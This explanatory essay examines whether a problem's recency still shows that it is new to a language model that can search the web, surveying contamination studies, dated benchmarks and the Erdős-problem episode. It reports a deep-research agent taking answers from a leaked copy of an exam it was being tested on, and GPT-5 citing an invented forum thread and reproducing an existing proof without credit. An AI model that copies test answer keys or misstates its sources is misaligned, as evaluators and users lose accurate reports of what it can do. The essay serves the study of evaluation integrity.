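# Whether a problem's age still shows that it is new to a language model that can search

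## What counts as memorised, looked up or worked out

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of writing. Researchers measure its abilities by setting it problems with checkable answers, but they worry that the collection already contained those problems. A common remedy is to pick problems newer than the model's training data. Many models can now search the web while they work, though, so it is no longer clear whether a problem's age shows that it is new to the model.

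Suppose a developer trains a model on text up to June. In September, someone posts a puzzle on a forum asking how many ways dominoes can cover an odd-shaped board with a square missing from its middle. Two days later, another user posts the answer with a full solution. In October, an evaluator gives the model the puzzle with web search on, and the model answers correctly.

### Three routes to the number

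The model could have reached the answer by *memorisation*, which means producing the answer, or most of it, from something that training stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This seems unlikely here because the puzzle appeared three months after the training data ended, but it is possible, since the same board may have appeared in a competition ten years ago under different wording. The model could also have used *retrieval*, which means taking information from a page or file that it opens while working on the problem. In October, it could open the forum thread. Or it could have used *fresh reasoning*, which means deriving an answer that it neither had in its weights nor read during the run.

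Real runs mix recall, search and reasoning. On the domino puzzle, for example, a model might recall from training that a count of this kind equals the determinant of a matrix that describes the board. It might not firmly remember how to choose the signs in the matrix when the board has a hole, so it looks up the rule. Then it writes down the matrix for this board and calculates the determinant. The result still counts as fresh reasoning because the model neither remembered the number nor found it online, and the three labels apply to the answer, not to the facts used to reach it.

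*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of case studies on Google's Gemini models, describes a problem in computational geometry where the model got past an obstacle by using the Kirszbraun extension theorem. This old theorem, from a distant part of mathematics, is about extending maps without stretching distances. The model's contribution was recognising that it applied.

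An answer counts as looked up if the system took it from a source, even after doing plenty of reasoning. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) shows a log of Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research working on a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The system first reached its own answer, which was wrong. It then found a copy of the exam, including the answers, on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, compared the two answers, and chose the one in the copy.

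A model can also appear to look up an answer it already remembers. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that on BrowseComp, a test of web research, models settled many questions in a few steps, which is consistent with quickly confirming what they remembered. On *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which uses recent material, that cluster of quick answers disappeared and the searches took far more rounds.

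Calculation can also affect a model's score. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of them when it could run code. Without a code interpreter it solved 68, having used up its token budget (its allowance of text) on repeated web searches. So a single score can depend on recall, lookup, calculation and reasoning.

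### Cutoffs, search tools and search agents

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. It usually falls some months before release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and its page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), gives June 2026 as both the training data cutoff and the "reliable knowledge cutoff", after which the model may know little about events or get them wrong. An evaluator who ran that model in October on a September puzzle would be in the situation above. The puzzle would be a *post-cutoff problem*, one that first appeared after the tested model's cutoff.

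A search tool lets a model send a query to a search engine and read the results. The text is added to the model's context alongside the question, and the model's weights don't change. A *search agent* is a language model that issues its own queries, opens pages and decides when to answer, so it may search and read dozens of times for one question. Evaluators call a test *open-book* if the model has access to the web or other outside documents and *closed-book* if it has none.

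A model that can search does not always do so. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* examines ChatGPT's inconsistent responses to the same prompt within a short period, and suggests that the cause may be inconsistency in when it searches. The results of a test that allows search may therefore include answers produced without searching, which can be identified only from the logs.

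### Why evaluators want more than a right answer

People test a model to predict how it will do on problems outside the test. They are looking for *generalisation*, which means using what the model learned from problems it has met to solve different ones. The machine-learning researcher Varoquaux uses addition to explain how this differs from memorising. Someone who memorises every addition of two numbers below ten can't go beyond that table without either mastering the logic of addition or memorising more. A language model can fail in a similar way. In work by Thomas McCoy and co-authors that Varoquaux cites, a model does well at calculating (9/5)x + 32 and badly at (7/5)x + 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is very common on the internet, while the second doesn't correspond to anything in particular.

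A correct answer alone doesn't show whether a model memorised it, looked it up or worked it out. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes gave correct answers to school mathematics questions in several languages without any written reasoning. The models might have worked out the answers internally, or the questions might have been in their training data.

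The second possibility is *training contamination*, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. It comes in degrees. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may need real multi-step reasoning to solve a fourth question, while for the second, solving the 10,001st can be closer to muscle memory. They reserve "memorisation" for nearly word-for-word reproduction and call the muscle-memory case "comprehension".

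Some answers are hard to classify as memorised, looked up or worked out. If a model has learned from 10,000 solved problems of one kind, its answer to the 10,001st is not in the weights, so the model did work it out, but this may have taken very little reasoning. Classification is hardest when there is a *near-duplicate*, an earlier problem so similar that its solution carries over with little change.

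Open-book tests add a second kind of leak, *search-time contamination*, in which a model taking a test retrieves material derived from that test, such as its questions or answers. The Hugging Face copy of the exam is a clear example. The September forum thread fits the definition less well, because it existed before any evaluator picked the puzzle and so does not derive from a test. The effect on the score is the same, since the model can copy the number from either source.

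Preventing both leaks still would not isolate reasoning. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), an audit of where AI agents' correct answers come from, acknowledges that its own clean condition, in which the auditors supply no answer, still mixes knowledge in the weights with ordinary problem solving.

### The dates behind a problem's age

A problem's age can mean the age of the problem itself, its wording or its answer. Each matters only in relation to two other dates, when training ended and when the test took place.

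| Date | In the puzzle case | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone first devises the problem | September at the latest, perhaps years earlier | If after the cutoff: memorisation of any solution written for this problem |
| This wording appears | September | If after the cutoff: memorisation of this text, but not of an older version |
| An answer first becomes public | Two days after the wording, as far as anyone knows | If after the cutoff: memorisation of a published answer. If after the test: retrieval of one too |
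| Training ends | June | Nothing alone; it is the line against which to set the first three |
| The test takes place | October | Nothing alone; if it precedes the first public answer, retrieval of that answer is out |

The third row matters most, but people check it least, because the date on a forum post shows only when that wording was written. None of the five rows can rule out fresh reasoning or establish it directly. It can only be inferred by ruling out memorisation and lookup.

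For the domino puzzle, then, the June cutoff excludes memorisation, provided that the September answer really was the first. It does not exclude retrieval. If the evaluator had run the test on the day after the puzzle appeared, there would have been no thread with a solution to find. Running it in October with the web disconnected has much the same effect, but then the test conditions, rather than the dates, exclude retrieval.

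The answer to a problem can be published before the problem is posed. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website that marks each as open or solved. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, mention that Marshall Hall published an offhand example in 1947 that settles problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have noticed. In cases like these, the answer's date is extremely hard to pin down. "Open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

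Feng and colleagues had run their own research agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The longest and most laborious step was checking whether correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. For three problems, Aletheia produced a correct solution that people later found in print. The team read through the logs and saw no sign that the agent had taken its argument directly from the published one. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed the published argument in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism", because logs can show only what a model did during the run, such as opening a page.

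Old problems can also be the safer choice. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a benchmark of 68 conjectures, many of them decades old, for which nobody knew a proof or disproof in August 2026. By 29 October, people and AI systems had settled 17 of them. None of the models Epoch AI had tested could have memorised a solution, because their latest published cutoff was June, before any of the solutions existed. The models couldn't look one up either, because they had no network connection, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. Although these problems are among the oldest in use, they carry less risk of memorisation or lookup than the September puzzle.

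### What "novel" can mean

Evaluators often move from "recent" to "novel" without saying novel in what sense. Three senses matter here.

A problem is *new to the model* if neither it nor a near-duplicate was in the training data. The philosopher Margaret Boden draws a matching distinction for people in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. She imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to the girl, and Boden gives her credit for it even though Shakespeare had it first. The credit becomes doubtful if an adult had been steering the conversation and supplying the key ideas.

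The answer to a problem can be *new to the public record*. Boden's second category is similar but stricter: an idea that, as far as anyone knows, no one has had before. The difference matters for testing. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the First Proof project, for which mathematicians contribute research problems they have already solved but whose solutions they have never posted online. Those answers are new to the public record, but they don't meet Boden's stricter standard because the mathematicians already know them.

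Finally, a problem can *need a new method*, which is by far the hardest sense to check. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the benchmark, that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. Boden's vocabulary helps a little by distinguishing creative work that explores an existing style of thinking from work that changes the style so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. Solving an open problem doesn't necessarily require either kind.

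Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, argue that the first two senses are converging for language models, because little will be new to a model that has absorbed nearly everything on record unless it is also new to humanity. That may be right in general, but the September puzzle is an exception. In October it is new to the model, as far as anyone can tell, even though its answer is already on the public record and counting domino coverings needs no new method.

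Evaluators disagree about whether a puzzle newer than a model's training data is still a fair test when the model can open a forum thread containing the answer. Some say it is, because the model cannot have learned the answer in training. Others say the puzzle's date is irrelevant if the model can look the answer up. A third view is that the date was only ever a proxy for whether the model could find the answer anywhere, in its weights or on the web.

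## The view that problems posted after training are a fair test

The case for recent problems is that they avoid training contamination. Researchers publish most of their tests on the internet, where developers also collect training text, so a test that stays public long enough tends to end up in the training data. If a model has no outside help and solves a problem posted after its training cutoff, it must have worked something out.

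### How public tests get into training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of the leak. Four base models (models trained to continue text but not to act as assistants) received some solved examples and one test question, then kept writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the answers, although none of them was in its input. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it reproduced 96% of the problems with their reference solutions. In one case it also reproduced a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the problems.

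When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. Still, leaks this uneven across models can change which one looks best.

SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. OpenAI put it together in 2024, and for a year and a half it was a standard measure of how well models write software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass tests it cannot see. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives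 two reasons.

One was faulty grading. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that reject correct solutions. The other was training contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the task in some cases:

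- GPT-5.2 described one fix precisely, including the new condition in the code, after seeing a fragment of the task description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to produce details of its text and its fix, down to the line numbers.

The two faults made each other worse. In one task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the project. A model working only from the description would have had little reason to add it. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how many points this added to their scores.

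OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder leaks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation despite the fewer leaks, because about 30% of those tasks were broken too.

A test that is newer than the training data cannot appear in it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that searches very large text collections for exact matches. In a collection ending in 2022, the tool classed 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, as contaminated. Newer benchmarks were initially clean when checked against older collections.

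### A natural experiment at the cutoff

To measure how much a leak helps, a researcher would ideally train the same model twice, once with the test in its data and once without, but outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) instead used the training cutoff as a natural experiment. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had a cutoff of September 2021. Codeforces, which runs programming contests, and Project Euler, which publishes mathematical puzzles usually solved with code, had been releasing problems for at least a decade by then and continued afterwards. The researchers could therefore compare problems from before the cutoff, which the models had probably seen, with similar problems from after it, which they probably had not.

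Evaluators often look for *post-cutoff decay*, which is a lower score on problems dated after the training cutoff than on those dated before it. But a drop could also mean that the later problems are harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore looked for a more specific trace. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how many copies the training data might contain. Then they fitted a regression which, for Codeforces, amounts to this equation, with separate values of *a*, *b* and *c* before and after the cutoff:

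log(odds of passing a test case) = *a* + *b* × difficulty + *c* × log(GitHub mentions)

If the models were remembering solutions, *c* should be positive before the cutoff, because more copies mean more chances to memorise. After the cutoff it should be about zero, because the models weren't trained on later copies. If popular problems were easier in a way the difficulty rating doesn't measure, *c* should be positive in both periods.

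GPT-4's results fitted the memorisation pattern. On the 6,693 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, each extra unit of log(GitHub mentions) was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing, while on the 1,378 later problems there was no detectable link. On Project Euler, the increase in odds before the cutoff was 47.8%, and GPT-4 solved none of the roughly 70 later problems. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the Codeforces effect was smaller, at 2.5%, and the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant, so Roberts and colleagues drew no conclusion about that model.

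These are old models, and their failure on every recent Project Euler problem is weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it doesn't require access to the training data or rely on developers to keep tests out of it. The files of BIG-Bench, an earlier benchmark, contained marker strings so that developers could recognise and exclude them, but the benchmark still ended up in GPT-4's training data.

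### Benchmarks with a steady supply of new questions

The advice from this work was to release benchmark problems gradually instead of all at once. Two projects from 2024 did so in different ways.

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected 511 problems published on three programming-contest sites between May 2023 and May 2024, and labelled each with its contest date. To test a new model, an evaluator counts only the problems that came out after the model's training cutoff, or after its release date if the developer has not published a cutoff.

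The problems' date labels also show scores dropping after a model's training cutoff. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the problems published on the site LeetCode in May 2023, but almost none of those published in September, when DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's official cutoff was November 2023, and its score dropped on LeetCode problems published from that month onwards.

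Training on old LeetCode problems explains the fall in DeepSeek's scores much better than a rise in the problems' difficulty that autumn would. Harder problems should have hurt other models as well, but Jain and colleagues found no comparable fall when GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models attempted the same problems. On AtCoder, another contest site, all the models' scores, including DeepSeek's, stayed fairly steady over the year.

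LiveBench covers more subjects and replaces its questions instead of leaving the evaluator to choose a time window. Its questions draw on recent mathematics competitions, news articles, datasets, film plots and research papers (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024, *LiveBench*). Each update replaces about a sixth of them, so the whole set is replaced in roughly six months. New questions stay private for their first month. Over the first two updates, the ranking of models barely changed (correlations above 0.997) and average scores fell by about 1.2%. So replacing the questions did not turn LiveBench into a different test, which had been a reasonable worry. It remains in use, and *Position* (2026) analyses results from 58 models on 21 of its datasets.

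### MathArena and the competition calendar

Mathematics competitions produce new, difficult problems every year, and their organisers check them for originality. *MathArena* (2025) uses these competitions to test language models. The researchers pick a competition that is hard for current models, copy out the problems and check them for errors. They run each model four times on each problem, as close to the competition date as they can. A program grades numerical answers, with a language model as a second check, and human experts grade proofs. The researchers publish the results with a warning beside any model that came out after the competition. In the first half of 2025, they tested 30 models on 149 problems from five competitions.

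Using the release date makes the test stricter than using the training cutoff, because a developer may misstate the cutoff. A model released in March did not train on a competition held in April.

*MathArena* also checks an older test that developers liked to quote, the 2024 edition of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US mathematical olympiad. Many models did better on it than on the 2025 edition. To allow for a difference in difficulty, the paper uses the scores of human contestants. In an invented example, a contestant at the 90th percentile solved 60% of the problems in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that scored 50% on the 2025 edition should then have scored about 60% on the 2024 edition. If it scored 80%, the difference in difficulty would not explain the other 20 points.

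Most models had 10 to 20 unexplained points, but QwQ-Preview-32B, an open model, had nearly 60. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition run by Harvard and MIT students, as one would expect if fewer copies of its problems had reached the training data. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not have the training data. A gap of 10 points on a 30-problem exam might have some other cause, but it is hard to think of one that would explain a gap of 60.

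New problems can also show that a model is good. The Stanford Math Tournament took place in April 2025, and its organisers had not published the questions when the MathArena researchers reported their results. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 88.7% of the questions and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 84.9%, while the top 1% of human contestants solved 77%. Nobody could attribute the models' scores to having seen the test. Even the best models, by contrast, scored below 25% on the proofs of the 2025 US olympiad.

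*MathArena* objects to private tests because outsiders cannot check the results, the owners can give some companies access and not others, and the tests are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract questions. A competition problem costs the evaluator almost nothing, and anyone can inspect it as soon as the models have answered.

### Questions from newly published papers

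By 2026 most competitions were too easy for the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena has retired them and moved to research mathematics. Its ArXivMath benchmark gets a new set of questions from recently published papers nearly every month, and each set leaves the active benchmark after three months.

A language model, GPT-6 Astra in the August edition, reads the abstracts of new papers and discards about 95% of them. It reads the remaining papers in full and writes one question for each, with a definite answer that the paper establishes. It then checks that the paper supports the answer, that no other answer is possible, that the question makes sense without the paper and gives no hints, and that the result is new. A person reviews the remaining questions. One edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes a day of human work.

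The check for novelty matters because a question can be based on a paper published last week even though its answer follows easily from a paper published in 1990. The procedure originally had automated checks to reject questions whose answers could be inferred from earlier work. Since August 2026 it has also favoured questions that were open until the new paper settled them. For 25 of that month's 57 questions, an earlier paper had stated that the answer was unknown. Such a statement is much better evidence of novelty than a publication date, although, as the Erdős problems showed, mathematicians sometimes call a question open when the answer is already in print.

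Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always do about equally well on editions from before and after their release, and take this as a sign that contamination is limited. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model released after an edition may have finished training before it. That edition would then be as new to the model as later ones, so we would expect similar scores.

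### Puzzles from the radio

Developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming. In *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) instead tested reasoning with the Sunday Puzzle, a word puzzle that the US radio network NPR sets its listeners each week and answers the following Sunday. In one, listeners must find a seven-letter food that turns into two synonyms when its first letter moves to fifth place (*brisket* becomes *risk* and *bet*). These puzzles are hard to solve, but they need only general knowledge and anyone can check the answers.

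The benchmark has 594 puzzles from thirteen years of broadcasts, so most are old, and the researchers thought it quite likely that models had trained on the transcripts, including the answers. They compared each model's accuracy on puzzles from before and after December 2024 and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.129). This is mildly reassuring, but the programme is weekly, so there were few recent puzzles to compare, and the test could easily have missed a real drop.

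Another result from the same benchmark seems more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 18% of the puzzles when it answered directly and 45% when it reasoned at length first. Both scores come from the same model, so it had memorized the same material each time. Long reasoning might help a model recall a partly memorized answer, but working through candidate words is a more natural explanation for a gain that large.

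The supply of new puzzles can run short. For *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), evaluators wanted word puzzles newer than those in existing benchmarks. They found 31 recent puzzles of one kind in the *New York Times*, but too few new ones from NPR, so they wrote 19 in the same style.

### What has to be true for the date to work

The test depends on knowing a model's training cutoff, which can be hard to establish because developers continue to train models after the main collection of text ends. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of later data. GPT-3.5-Turbo's results on problems posted after its official cutoff still showed a faint link with how often those problems were mentioned on GitHub, and Roberts and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more recent problems. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested Claude 3.7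 Sonnet, whose cutoff was November 2024, on problems from the December 2024 Putnam competition and still listed contamination as a risk. Using problems that appear after the model's release removes most of the doubt.

The problem must also have no earlier version that the model could have learned. Competition organisers try to ensure this but do not always succeed. *MathArena* reports that eight AIME 2025 problems were already online in similar form.

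An evaluator who compares a model's scores before and after a cutoff needs problems of equal difficulty, because the score can drop either when the later problems are harder or when the model can't recall them from training. Equal difficulty isn't necessary for testing only whether a model can solve unseen problems. Roberts and colleagues found no significant change in the difficulty ratings or topics of their problems, yet the median length of a public test input on Codeforces had grown from 18 characters to 38. MathArena's human percentiles and LiveCodeBench's comparison models are therefore valuable for checking whether difficulty has changed. ArXivMath has no human scores for such a check. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on MathArena, scored 64.9% on the August questions and 45.7% on October's, and we can't tell from those two scores alone whether the October set was harder or some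 of the August results had leaked.

Finally, the model must not be able to look up the answer. This was hardly a concern for the models that Roberts and colleagues tested in 2023, which answered from their weights, but it is one now that models can search. In one LiveBench task, a model receives the abstract of a recent paper with spelling mistakes added and has to return the corrected text. The original abstract is on the web, so a model with a search tool could copy it.

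### Taking the test without search

Supporters of dated problems can accept all of this about search and still keep their method, because the evaluator decides whether a model can search. Dekoninck and colleagues take their problems from public papers, and they say that unrestricted search could expose the answers and invalidate the results. They therefore run every model in a closed environment with Python and mathematical software but no internet connection, so it can do calculations but can't open the paper that contains the answer.

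An evaluator who wants to leave search on can run the test before anyone posts a solution. That window was two days for the domino puzzle. For a competition, it may mean testing on the day or arranging to get the problems before the organisers publish them. LiveBench also keeps its newest questions private for a month, although the articles and papers they are based on may already be public.

Switching off search means testing a model that is not quite the product most people use, and testing within two days of a puzzle's appearance takes some organisation. Without search, a model can still give memorised answers, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did when it wrote out HumanEval with no internet connection, so the problem's date still matters.

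## The view that search makes the posting date irrelevant

Evaluators can switch search off, but most people use these models with it on. Suppose someone gives the September domino puzzle to a search agent in October and gets the right number. Some would say that the puzzle's date is no help in working out how the agent got it. Their argument goes like this:

1. A problem's posting date mattered because it showed what the training data could not contain.
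2. A model that can search can read what people posted after its training cutoff.
3. A model can also reason its way to an answer that it never saw.
4. So the posting date no longer shows whether a problem is new to the model.

Sceptics conclude from this that success on a recent puzzle is no evidence of generalisation, since the model may have copied the answer. Others conclude that the date should not matter, because finding an answer is part of the ability. None of the people quoted below makes the whole argument. Most were reacting to one particular result, and several were discussing old problems.

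### The sceptical conclusion

In October 2025, OpenAI staff gave the sceptics a good example. Sebastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, a second post then listed ten such problems, and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" ones. eWeek reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions. Weil deleted his post.

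The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson was harsher, writing in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, complained that people had taken "found a solution" to mean an original discovery. The critics were right about Weil's announcement. The problems were decades old, so nobody was relying on a recent date, but readers took the word "open" as a sign that there was no answer to find, just as evaluators do with a recent date.

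A less famous case supports the sceptics better, because it fooled experts who were watching closely. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of researchers' reports on using the model, describes a question about error-correcting codes that had interested Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan for years. The question can be put in terms of *n* dots, with a line joining every pair. A "check" is any set of these lines, and it catches a group of dots if an odd number of its lines run between members of the group. Guruswami and Gopalan wanted to know how many checks it takes to catch every group of two or more dots.

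A simple random argument shows that about *n* checks are enough. GPT-5 first gave *n* as the answer and supported it with faulty arguments and an invented thread on a question-and-answer site. When Guruswami and Gopalan challenged it, it produced an elegant, correct proof that at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. They then found a construction that needs exactly that many, which completed the answer. Soon afterwards they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years before. GPT-5's proof was identical to Alon's, but the model had not mentioned him. When they asked again, GPT-5 Pro named the paper.

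This looked like fresh reasoning because the model made mistakes, responded to criticism and arrived at a proof that neither researcher had seen. The case should make anyone cautious about inferring reasoning from a transcript that looks like hard work, but it is a poor argument against using dates to judge whether a problem is new to a model. Alon's paper was old enough that GPT-5 could have learned the proof in training, without searching. The question seemed new because nobody had published it in that form, but the date to check was when the answer was published.

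*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that finds and copies a test's answers may do badly on questions that are not on the web. This is the best reason to distrust a high open-book score, but the paper does not conclude that such scores are worthless. It recommends keeping agents away from the answers, and its suggestions include generating new questions, which would make little sense if newness no longer mattered.

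### The permissive conclusion

The same Erdős episode is also the best case for the other side. Bubeck's original post called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search", and the details in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* make this skill more impressive than it sounds.

Problem 339 appears in a 100-page paper, alongside many other problems, and roughly 700 later works cite that paper. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page. Other searches required some mathematics:

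- Problem 515 asks about integrals of a certain kind of function along a path to infinity. The paper that settles it mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. It proves something more general, about "subharmonic" functions, and a reader has to see that the logarithm of the original function's size is one of these. The paper's definition also has to allow for points where that logarithm is infinite, and GPT-5 helped the researchers check that it does.
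- Problem 750 asks for a large set of points in a network with no links between them. GPT-5 found a paper about a slightly different object, a large part of the network that splits into two sides with no links within either side. Without being asked, it pointed out that the bigger side is the set that Erdős wanted.
- The answer to problem 1043 was in a brief comment between two theorems, and the published review of the paper had missed it. Most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

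The missing step in problem 750 is easy, but an ordinary search engine could not have supplied it, so supplying it went beyond copying. Scientific American describes a similar mixture across about 100 Erdős problems that AI tools helped move into the "solved" column in the months after that October. The tools mostly searched the literature, but in many cases they combined known theorems into new or improved solutions.

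There is also a theoretical case for treating search as a kind of reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a process in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on the results of earlier steps, and they give web search as an example. An agent that searches again with a different technical term because of what it read on a page fits this definition, but one that copies a number from the first result hardly does, although both may get the same mark.

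Manifold's prediction market *Will a team consisting primarily of ML models complete MIT Mystery Hunt* applies the permissive rule to an annual weekend of very hard puzzles. A model may search the internet, provided that the model itself initiates the search. This seems sensible, because human teams search too, and there should be no published solutions to find during the hunt.

Not everyone who dismisses concerns about training data believes that search makes the posting date irrelevant. In a Hacker News discussion of *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, a reader asked whether research questions with known answers might be in the training data. Another reader, andy99, replied that this "isn't really relevant for a modern LLM". andy99 was not talking about search, but arguing that models have already learned the standard techniques in training, so nobody should be surprised when a model uses one to solve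 a problem. andy99 wanted to see a solution by a novel technique, which is a stricter demand than a recent date.

The posting date doesn't matter to someone who only wants the number of domino coverings, and they should be glad if the agent finds it on a forum. But that success doesn't necessarily predict how the agent will do on a board that nobody has discussed. A company choosing an agent for its own unpublished problems needs to know how it does on new problems.

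Dates also matter to someone who only wants to test search. The Decoder reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, a test of web research, without internet access, and that search often added little to the models' scores. A search test needs questions that the model can't answer without searching, and the easiest way to write them is to use recent events.

### What human contestants can look up

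A more interesting defence of the permissive view compares models with people. After old versions of some AIME 2025 problems turned up online, Rute (2025), in *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, asked an online mathematics forum whether it was possible to write completely new competition problems. Joseph Myers, who had helped to select the problems for the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, replied that a few olympiad problems had turned out to be known already. A contestant who knows the solution to such a problem can write it down and get full marks, "a quick 7". So an AI that has seen the problem before has no unfair advantage over a contestant who has.

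This seems correct as a point about fairness. Myers limited it to material that was public at the time of the competition, so it does not cover a model that reads solutions posted afterwards. It also concerns what a contestant remembers, since contestants cannot search the web during the exam.

A remembered solution can earn full marks, but it is weaker evidence of ability than a new one. The olympiad's organisers seem to agree, since they work hard to remove known problems, and in 2019 they rejected some that had appeared in journals in the 1930s and 1940s. When a known problem does slip through, Myers thinks that few if any contestants will know it. A model trained on much of the mathematical literature is far more likely to. Another participant in the discussion, Alex Meiburg, gave the example of a 1983 olympiad problem about whether one can choose 1,983 different whole numbers up to 100,000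 with no three evenly spaced. As Meiburg understands it, papers published by 1936 already contained enough to make this trivial.

*CresOWLve* (2026), a benchmark built from quiz questions, gives a similar reason for not comparing the models it tests directly with human players. The humans play live, under a time limit and without the internet, while the models have trained on nearly all of it.

Programming contests are a closer match for a search agent, because Codeforces lets contestants reuse other people's code if it was written and published, or at least distributed, before the round began. In 2021 a user called kostka pointed out that two of the site's best contestants had solved a problem by submitting another programmer's solution from a 2013 training camp, with the comments still in Polish. Commenters noted that the problem was supposed to be the hardest of the round. They argued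 about whether code that had circulated only privately counted as published, and some thought the organisers' reuse of an old problem was worse than the copying.

The people in that argument cared about when the solution became available and to whom, not when the round's problem was posted. The site kept this approach when it introduced a rule on AI. Under *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024), matching code from two contestants is evidence of cheating unless the code was already public before the round. So even a contest that allows lookup still depends on the date when code became public.

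### From a possible lookup to an actual one

The argument's first premise, that evaluators used the date to rule out memorisation, is true. They still can, because a search tool doesn't change what was in the training data. If the September puzzle and its answer are both really new, the date still removes one of the three explanations for the agent's success.

The premise that a model with search can read later material is also true, but "can" covers a lot. For the agent to copy the domino answer, all of the following must happen:

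- The agent has search switched on and decides to use it.
- Someone has already posted the answer where the agent can reach it.
- The search engine has indexed that page.
- The agent's queries bring the page up, and the agent opens it.
- The agent recognises the answer as correct and uses it.

Search can fail even when the information is public. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests models on recent news, and accuracy ranges from about 10% to 90% depending on the model, the software around it and how much searching it may do. Finding a relevant page may not be enough. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a test from factual questions for which web searches return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results, and even the best reasoning models they tried had serious trouble with it. A forum thread with three different domino counts would pose the same difficulty.

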